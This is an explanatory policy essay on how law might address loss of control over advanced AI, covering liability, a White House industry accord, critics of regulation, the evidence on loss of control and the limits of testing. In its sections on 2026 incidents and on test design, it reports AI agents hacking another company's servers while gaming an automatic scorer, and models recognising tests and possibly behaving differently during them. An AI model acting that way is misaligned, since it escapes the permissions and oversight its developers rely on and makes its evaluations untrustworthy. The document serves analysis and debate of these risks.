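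SB 3444 stalled in committee in May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The frontier laws that states did enact neither provide such a shield nor make developers pay victims. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that California's SB 53 dropped SB 1047's provision on liability for harm. Victims cannot sue under Illinois's enacted law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Compensation therefore still depends mainly on ordinary tort law.

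### Damage that no company could pay for

A company can lose no more than it owns, so if a disaster costs 100 times what the company is worth, the threat of damages reflects only a hundredth of the harm. If the disaster kills everyone, nobody will be left to sue. Weil accepts this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate.

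His solution is for courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases, before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes harm that a court can compensate but that could plausibly have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay compensation plus a further sum that reflects the larger risk it took.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans to use a model that has a one in ten chance of causing a near miss and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying each chance by the amount at stake gives these averages:

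| | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Company's expected payment, ordinary damages | Company's expected payment, Weil's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | $100 million | $10 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Catastrophe | $10 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | | $1.01 billion | $20 million | $1.01 billion |

Under ordinary damages, the company would never pay for $990 million of the expected harm. If a near miss has a one in ten chance of happening, a court would have to add $9.9 billion in punitive damages to each one to recover that amount on average.

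Now suppose a precaution costs $200 million and halves both risks. It prevents $505 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Under ordinary damages, it would save the company only $10 million, so the company would refuse it. Under Weil's approach, it would save the company the full $505 million, so the company would buy it.

The calculation depends on near misses being much more likely than catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss were one in 1,000, the punitive damages would have to be $990 billion, almost ten times what the company is worth. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter a disaster with no smaller incidents before it, which is the kind that supporters of a ban fear most.

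A company might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a cheap filter that stopped only small break-ins could save it $1 billion in expected payments. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replies that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. That is sensible, but a court would have to estimate the connection as well as the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

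The size of the awards is another obstacle. In the example, the punitive damages are 99 times the ordinary damages, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards far above nine times will be constitutional. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

Insurance is the other main reply. Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A developer could then pay victims more than its own assets would cover. Insurers would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards, and a developer with poor ones would pay more or fail to get cover. Zick expects insurers to ask for evidence of containment after the July attack, though he notes that existing policies assume a human attacker. Insurance would let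 liability deal with larger disasters, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion, and nobody could claim on a policy after human extinction.

The incidents of 2026 expose a more immediate problem, which is that a court can award near-miss damages only if a victim knows about the break-in and sues. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic found it in its own records. If each discovery could cost billions, a company would have a strong reason not to search. A duty to report incidents would help only if companies also had to look for them. Ramakrishnan considers the incentive not to search perverse, because society relies on developers to investigate risks that outsiders cannot see. He therefore wants government or neutral experts to check that developers investigate these risks, with tort law in a supporting role.

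## The case against new binding rules

Weil and Ramakrishnan want existing law to put more pressure on AI developers. The Trump administration and several free-market writers think lawmakers should leave development largely alone, because they fear that new rules would slow growth and benefit China. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means. Critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender think lawmakers are worrying about the wrong danger, and want strict laws against the harm that AI already causes.

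### Growth and small errors

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple a fast-growing industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a call for "permissionless innovation", which means that people may build and sell new technology without asking first, and the government steps in if it does harm. The Statement on Superintelligence instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to build the technology.

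In March 2026 the administration turned this outlook into advice for Congress. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended against creating any new federal body to write rules for AI. Existing agencies would oversee AI in the industries they know, and companies would take the lead on standards. Congress would also set up "regulatory sandboxes", which are trial schemes with lighter rules, unrelated to the sandboxes that hold models during tests.

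Existing agencies know their industries better than a new department would. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, understands medical devices. But a model that a laboratory is still testing doesn't belong to any industry yet, so no agency would clearly be responsible for it. The White House came closest to addressing the control problem when it recommended that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the risks.

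The summer's incidents did not change Trump's general position. On 29 September he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He added that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation, according to an earlier Associated Press version of the story (2026). Reports of a speech he gave in November differ on a crucial word. Trump opposes any form of "robust" regulation in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, but the word is "globalist" in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The second wording would leave more room for national rules.

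Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argues that fewer restrictions could also make AI safer. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (2025), he wants the law to tolerate errors that are "small and diverse", as long as developers learn from them. If a law keeps a model off the market, nobody finds out how it fails in ordinary use. Frazier therefore favours pilot programmes, legal protection for companies that experiment, and a federal body to collect reports on the results. He objects to the fixed thresholds in California's and New York's laws because experts don't yet agree on how large the risks are or what careful development looks like.

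Commercial drones are one example of the harm caution can do. According to Reason, the United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Drones deliver blood to remote villages in parts of Africa, but Thierer says American law does not allow this. Records of drone accidents don't include patients who die waiting for blood, so regulators can easily overlook the harm caused by delay. Thierer also fears that officials would abuse a power to shut down AI systems. The same article mentions a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because it could have threatened free speech.

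Frazier and Thierer are right that caution also harms people, and laboratories did learn from the July attack. But Frazier's argument depends on errors being small, like a drone crash that hurts only the people underneath, and nobody can promise that a loss of control would be so limited. The errors of 2026 were also less diverse than they looked, since the break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models all resulted from one testing firm's faulty configuration. And a company can learn only from errors it notices, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its own. Compulsory incident reports, which California already requires, would supply some of the evidence Frazier wants.

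### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) accepts that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But it compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. It expects AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt.

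Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's abilities from its power, meaning how much it can change the world. In their account, a system's abilities first give it power, which then lets it escape control. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that a powerful system has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the first step, because even a highly capable system can do little damage without access to anything important.

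Many of their methods come from other kinds of engineering:

- giving a system access only to what it needs for its task;
- monitoring it and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit;
- making its actions reversible;
- using simpler, more reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones.

They expect companies to adopt such methods largely out of self-interest, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Companies also tend to test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If a robot was told to buy paperclips quickly and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory.

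A deceptive system could behave well in minor tasks while it waits for a major one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an important engineering problem that developers can solve. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and combine several defences. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident because they believe AI alone will not be much more capable than people who use AI. If it is, the people supervising it could lose their advantage.

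Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but research could settle the question. They want governments to fund that research and to prefer measures that would help whether or not the risk is real, such as transparency. An asteroid strike can be a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. More observations would not settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor reject "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who may have powerful AI, because it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves.

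They defended this position in spring 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unforeseen dangers justify extraordinary government powers. The reply gives three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it responds to harm that has not happened yet, restricts people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. On the last point, a licensing statute would be less extraordinary than the export controls the government used against Anthropic that June.

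Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objection is that restrictions would delay the spread of AI capabilities only briefly. Inspectors can track enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that wanted its restrictions to last would have to control open models as well, and then approve each release. They would rather spend the money on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could pay people who find security flaws, help hospitals, schools and power grids test their defences with AI, and screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully. They admit that the US government has done little of this, and warn that it may be forced into harsher measures if it doesn't start.

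This reply predates the attack on Hugging Face and is mainly about misuse. The attack supports part of its case. Hugging Face showed resilience by detecting the intruders before OpenAI did and analysing the break-in with an open model. OpenAI had also omitted a standard precaution by not running its reasoning monitors on the tests.

But the attack also exposed a gap in the two-step argument. The agents took control of Hugging Face's servers by hacking, without anyone granting it to them, so their ability led directly to power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the risks to come mainly from deployment, whereas most of the July activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Their methods of control would still be useful inside a laboratory, but OpenAI's customers could not have enforced them there, while a legal duty could have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safety regulation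 should fill the gaps that markets leave. They also support requirements for transparency and audits, so they mainly oppose bans and licences.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Gebru, a computer scientist, and Bender, a linguist, responded to the 2023 pause letter by calling for rules on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. They argue that harm comes from companies' present conduct, and that warnings about runaway machines make the machines look responsible. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* that year that the warnings also suit technology companies, because an executive who tells legislators that a product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is. Legislatures have limited time, and people denied jobs by biased systems still need their help. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial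 in the journal *Nature* that similarly called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is causal, so it needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that such talk and excitement about AI could have risen together because ChatGPT caused both. Even if the talk did increase investment, that would not show that it drew attention away from present harms.

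Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all read alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how great their impact would be.

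The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
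| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in the May study, and the drop narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June study did not reproduce it. Participants in the June study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

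These experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses, but they are weaker evidence about legislatures. A participant can rate both dangers highly, whereas a committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding and regulatory attention.

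Recent laws and proposals suggest that lawmakers can deal with both present harms and the risk of runaway AI. Biden's order covered bias as well as self-replication, and most of the White House's recommendations in March 2026 concerned present matters such as children's safety, fraud and household electricity bills. The recommendations omit some of the harms that worry Gebru and Bender most, but fear of runaway AI is unlikely to be the reason, since the document hardly mentions it.

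### The White House accord

The administration's main alternative to the binding law that Gebru and Bender want is self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The heads of some other large AI companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, met Trump that day but did not sign.

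The accord describes four layers of protection, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
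3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is more relevant to loss of control than the voluntary commitments of 2023 because it covers training and explicitly mentions unintended hacking. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents before they signed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

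Supporters of self-regulation can argue that the companies understand their systems better than officials do and can act at once, while a law might take years. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

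The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Like the auditors in Illinois, they could find that a company's controls work as intended without judging whether they are good enough. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the findings or to stop work on a dangerous model.

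In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government objects to the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. The criticism is slightly too harsh, since the signatories also say their companies are "committed to doing this". But they set no deadline or measure of success, so an outsider would still find it hard to show that a company had failed.

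The companies that signed the accord accept that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law. That weakens the accord as an argument against legislation, since the companies apparently consider the steps suitable for a statute. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

### How earlier promises have fared

When seven companies made their commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". Their main testing promise applied only to major public releases, so OpenAI could have kept it and still have run the internal model that attacked Hugging Face. A voluntary promise can fail even if nobody breaks it, because the company that writes it can leave out the most important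 case.

Promises to pause have a worse record. In 2023 Anthropic made a unilateral commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety rules. The company argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It had also hoped its policy would encourage governments to adopt similar rules, but they had been slow to do so. Anthropic kept other commitments, including regular public reports on the risks of its models.

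Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, and a pause by one company might well achieve little. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. If a company may withdraw the promise because its competitors are moving quickly, the public cannot rely on it when it matters. Anthropic's explanation also strengthens the case for a law that binds every developer.

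Companies sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused part of its training after the July attack, and on 28 September it postponed the release of its Astra 6.1 model because the model did not meet the company's safety standards in internal tests. This probably cost OpenAI money, so it is evidence for self-regulation. However, the company wrote the standards, ran the tests and will decide when the model has passed. It also postponed the release the day before the White House meeting, when lawmakers were under pressure to intervene, so its restraint may not show how companies would behave without the threat of legislation.

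Competitors that voluntarily agree to slow down may also be accused of restricting competition. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm warns that the accord's regular meetings on standards could raise the same concern. Companies that want to slow down together might therefore need Congress to pass a law allowing it.

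## How likely is loss of control, and can control be shown in advance?

Whether lawmakers should help companies slow down together or adopt one of the stricter proposals depends partly on how likely a loss of control is, and on whether a developer could show in advance that its system will stay under control. If developers could show this, a regulator could license the safe systems and refuse the rest. Otherwise, the law has to settle what happens to a system that nobody has shown to be either safe or dangerous.

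### Why expert estimates differ so much

Bengio and colleagues separately examine the three conditions for a loss of control: the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and the opportunity to do so. They do not give a numerical estimate of the risk, and they count the lack of such estimates among the main gaps in the evidence.

The abilities that could let an AI escape human control include planning over long periods, deceiving people, evading monitoring and copying itself. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and how strong each ability would have to be. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough, because they lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. That judgement was out of date within five months, when OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on another company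 for days.

Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing could set up new machines to run on, which a customer-service chatbot could not do.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the first edition of the safety report on how experts disagree. Some consider a loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and a third group thinks the likelihood is modest but that the risk deserves governments' attention because the harm could be so severe. People in the third group can support strict laws without believing that disaster is probable.

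People who read the same evidence can reach very different estimates of how likely loss of control is, because several things would all have to be true for it to happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a four-step argument by Dung (2025) that by 2100 people will be able to build AI that could disempower humanity, somebody will build it, it will be misaligned, and it will try to take power. Two experts can disagree widely about the overall probability without either holding an extreme view about any single step. An expert who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, arrives at 41 percent, while one who gives each step 30 percent arrives at less than 1 percent.

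Stix and colleagues also give no numbers, but argue that society will almost certainly face a loss-of-control threat at some point. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put ever more capable systems in charge of important work, until a single fault could start a loss of control. That fault could be misalignment, or a malfunction in a system with the right goals. The argument is plausible, but it is persuasive largely because it sets no time limit. A danger with a 1 percent chance each year has a 63 percent chance of happening within a century. Legislators need to know whether the yearly chance is closer to 1 percent or to 0.001 percent, which the argument does not establish.

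### How good the experimental evidence is

In a review published in 2026, Uuk and his co-authors assessed the quality of the experiments behind these fears and concluded that the evidence makes a loss of control "weakly plausible". The label describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and it does not mean that the danger is small.

The researchers began with eight properties that writers on the subject treat as necessary for an AI system to seek power and escape control. They chose 19 studies, some of which tested more than one property, giving 25 assessments. For each assessment, three of the researchers considered whether the experiment measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each point "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient".

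A single "insufficient" score made a result "speculative". Two or more "reasonable" scores made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found evidence against it. Results in between counted as "weakly" plausible or implausible. The authors then combined the studies of each property and estimated how stricter or more generous scoring would change the outcome.

| Property | Meaning | Studies for / against | Judgement | Range from strict to generous scoring |
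|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans independently | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creating and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning the wrong goal from training, as in the coin experiment | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
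| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how people score it | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
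| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The evidence on deception is the broadest, but in most of those experiments the researchers strongly steered the model towards deceiving. The studies of self-preservation have a similar weakness. In one, a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the model may simply have been solving the problem it was given.

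No study received a "reasonable" score for realism. Uuk and colleagues suggest this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since responsible researchers cannot let a model try to escape into the real world. But the experiments could have been better even within the laboratory. Under the paper's rules, a study with a "cautious" score for realism could still be rated "highly plausible" if its other two scores were "reasonable", and no study that found a dangerous property met that standard.

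The scoring also relied on judgement. All three raters agreed on 60 percent of the scores, and nearly four-fifths of all their ratings were "proceed with caution". Choosing studies for their influence probably favoured alarming results, because null results attract less attention. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though a stronger verdict than "weakly" plausible would have helped that campaign more.

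The review covers studies of models that date from mid-2025 at the latest, though its date could easily lead a reader to think it assesses current models. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, so it leaves out the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

The break-ins were more realistic than the experiments, because the victims were real companies and nobody had planned for the models to attack them. They are good evidence of two properties in the table. OpenAI's agents made and carried out plans without direction, and they spent much of their effort trying to deceive an automatic scorer, which is reward hacking.

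They are much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power or try to preserve themselves. A well-known theory, instrumental convergence, predicts that an agent with almost any goal will gather resources and resist interference, because both help it achieve that goal. The July attack fits the prediction about resources, since the agents took over servers in pursuit of a test score, but it does not support the prediction about resistance. OpenAI regained control by stopping the runs, and the alarming scenarios depend on a system that would prevent this.

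The incidents do not show how likely a loss of control is either, because nobody knows how many break-ins it would take before one became impossible to reverse. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one in 23,500 test runs, whereas Mythos 5 did severe harm in about 80 percent of the simulated runs. The figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things. The simulation put the model in the position where the real break-in had happened, while most of the ordinary runs presumably offered no such opening. This suggests that opportunity matters a great deal, and developers have more influence over opportunity than over the goals a model has learned.

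### A theorem about containment

Mathematics might settle how dangerous a system is if experience cannot. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that it can give only a discouraging answer, because total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their proof is short and does not depend on how the AI works.

It relies on the halting problem, the problem of predicting whether a computer program will finish or run forever. This can be very hard. For example, a program might try one number after another, looking for an exception to an unproved mathematical claim, and stop when it finds one. It will stop only if the claim is false, so anyone who could predict whether it stops would know whether the claim is true. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single method can correctly predict whether a program will finish for every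 program and every input.

Alfonseca and his co-authors show that a perfect safety check would be such a method.

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, the checker always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program, called T, and ask whether it will ever stop. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
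3. Write a new program with two instructions. It first runs T, and when T has finished, it does something that harms people.
4. If T stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful instruction.
5. Give the new program to the checker. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
6. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T, and it could do the same for any other program. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

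The argument about programs in general extends to superintelligence on the assumption that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that there is at least one harmful action it could take. Checking the machine would then be as hard as checking every possible program.

The theorem uses a stricter definition of containment than the usual one. A control strategy must block the machine when it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. Keeping the machine switched off prevents all harm, and the theorem does not rule out doing so, but this fails the definition only because it also blocks everything useful.

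A regulator who approves only systems proved safe would not need a perfect checker. A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid ever approving a harmful program by refusing whenever it is in doubt, though it will then also refuse some harmless programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that any attempt to solve the halting problem goes wrong in infinitely many cases, but can still succeed in others.

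### Proof for a particular system

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a similar point when newspapers took up the theorem. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts that no procedure can check every program, but points out that engineers need to understand particular programs. A program that prints one harmless sentence and then stops is entirely predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets an exact specification, and have applied it to an operating system.

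Alfonseca and his co-authors address formal verification in their paper and argue that it works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a superintelligence that could help with epidemics or poverty would be too general to verify, because it would have to take in information about the whole world. CSER answers that designers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

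Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest how to make models safe by design, so that nobody would have to establish their safety afterwards. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary finished model is aligned. They would therefore build models from a limited set of operations, each proven to be aligned, and add a rule that forces the model to stop after a finite number of steps.

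CSER is right about the theorem, but its reply offers little reassurance about the models that companies sell now. Developers train enormous networks on text and then try to find out what the networks have learned, rather than assembling them from proven parts. No one can yet define "does not harm people" precisely enough to prove that a model meets the definition. For now, proof is more realistic for narrow claims about a model's surroundings, such as that a sandbox blocks a certain kind of connection.

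People use most software without proof that it is safe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues observe in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that nobody can prove a phone app will not set off a nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. In the 2021 version of the paper, they conclude that the best anyone can hope for is a very small rate of error. The law tolerates small error rates in aircraft and medicines, where engineers and doctors can measure them.

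### Tests that are dangerous or uninformative

It may be impossible to measure the error rate of long-term planning agents, the subject of *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues. These AI systems are designed to prefer whichever plan will best serve a goal over a long period. If developers train such an agent to maximise a reward, it has a reason to protect the reward from interference, including by people who might switch it off.

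Michael Cohen, then a researcher at Berkeley, set out the conditions for loss of control in a podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy. The agent would have to be at least as good as people at working out how the world functions, and it would have to be able to take over successfully. Cohen does not think every long-term planner would be harmful, but he claims that nobody knows how to build one that could take over but would decline to.

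To find out whether a very capable agent of this kind would escape, testers could give it a real opportunity, but if it is dangerous, the test itself could cause a disaster. They could instead give it a fake opportunity, but the agent might recognise it as fake. An agent that has the goal of being released would then have good reason to behave well until the test is over. *Position* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI agents, compares this to people's behaviour in job interviews. If the agent passes, the testers cannot tell whether it is safe or recognised the test.

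Cohen adds that years of good results would not show that the method will keep working. Testers might trick one generation of agents after another and publish hundreds of papers about it. The method would still fail with the first agent able to recognise the trick, and that agent would be more capable than all those before it.

Cohen and his co-authors conclude that developers should not be allowed to build AI systems that are sufficiently capable long-term planners, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen accepts that such a rule would also stop some harmless systems, and says lawmakers should relax it once the science improves. He would permit other designs, such as systems that only imitate people. He also proposes an agent that works in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the door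 opens. He admits businesses would find this setup inconvenient.

Events in 2026 illustrate both halves of the dilemma. The attack on Hugging Face began as a test of hacking ability, so the test itself caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognize test questions as tests, and warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task might be a test.

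These findings seem to contradict Uuk and colleagues, who rated situational awareness "weakly implausible". Their studies used older models, which explains some of the difference. They also worried that a model might appear to understand its situation only because it had memorised published test questions. That concern is reasonable when measuring situational awareness, but it does little to weaken Cohen's argument, because a model that recognises a test from memory can still behave differently during it.

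However, a model that recognises a test does not necessarily exploit it. Models have adjusted their behaviour in some laboratory experiments, but the researchers had often told them what was at stake.

Despite this dilemma, simulations can still expose problems when a model misbehaves, even if good behaviour in them is uninformative. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, monitor its written reasoning, and combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Bengio and colleagues describe this work as promising but young. Uuk and colleagues doubt that examining a model's internal workings will be enough, since scientists who understand how a virus works still cannot predict how it will spread through a population.

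Developers can also learn from failures in real use. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on these tests made it safer in practice. This is a good way to deal with mistakes that people survive, but Cohen is concerned about an agent whose first serious failure might leave nobody able to develop new tests.

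### Who loses when nobody can show either

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In most areas of law, it decides only the close cases. But the evidence on whether AI can be controlled may stay inconclusive for years, so who has to prove what could decide nearly every case.

| Rule | Who has to show what | Result if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | The victim has to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm | The developer pays nothing |
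| Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce has to show an imminent catastrophic risk | The company may continue |
| EU Code of Practice | The company has to find the risk acceptable under criteria it wrote itself | The company adds safeguards or holds the model back |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Those who want to build it need broad scientific consensus and public support | The ban stays |
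| Proposal by Cohen and colleagues | Developers need a valid way to test the system | Nobody may build it |

When officials or victims have to prove danger, the developer can go ahead until they do, and people who never agreed to the risk bear part of it. The developer also holds most of the evidence. And if Cohen is right, there may be no conclusive proof that a very capable agent is dangerous until it acts.

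If developers have to prove safety and can't, they lose the product and the public loses its benefits. The difficulty of proving safety depends on the standard of proof. The open letter of March 2023 called for systems to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which is less than certainty but hard to meet if passing a test is weak evidence of safety. With today's methods, a law that required mathematical certainty about a general-purpose system would amount to an indefinite ban.

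The main argument for making developers prove safety is that a mistaken ban is easier to reverse than a mistaken approval. Lawmakers can lift a ban later, although that will not help patients who died waiting for a treatment, but a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. Uuk and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific agreement is no reason to delay protection against irreversible harm. They also think regulators should not apply one standard of evidence to every risk, because a loss of control will look less proven than a simpler danger of the same size.

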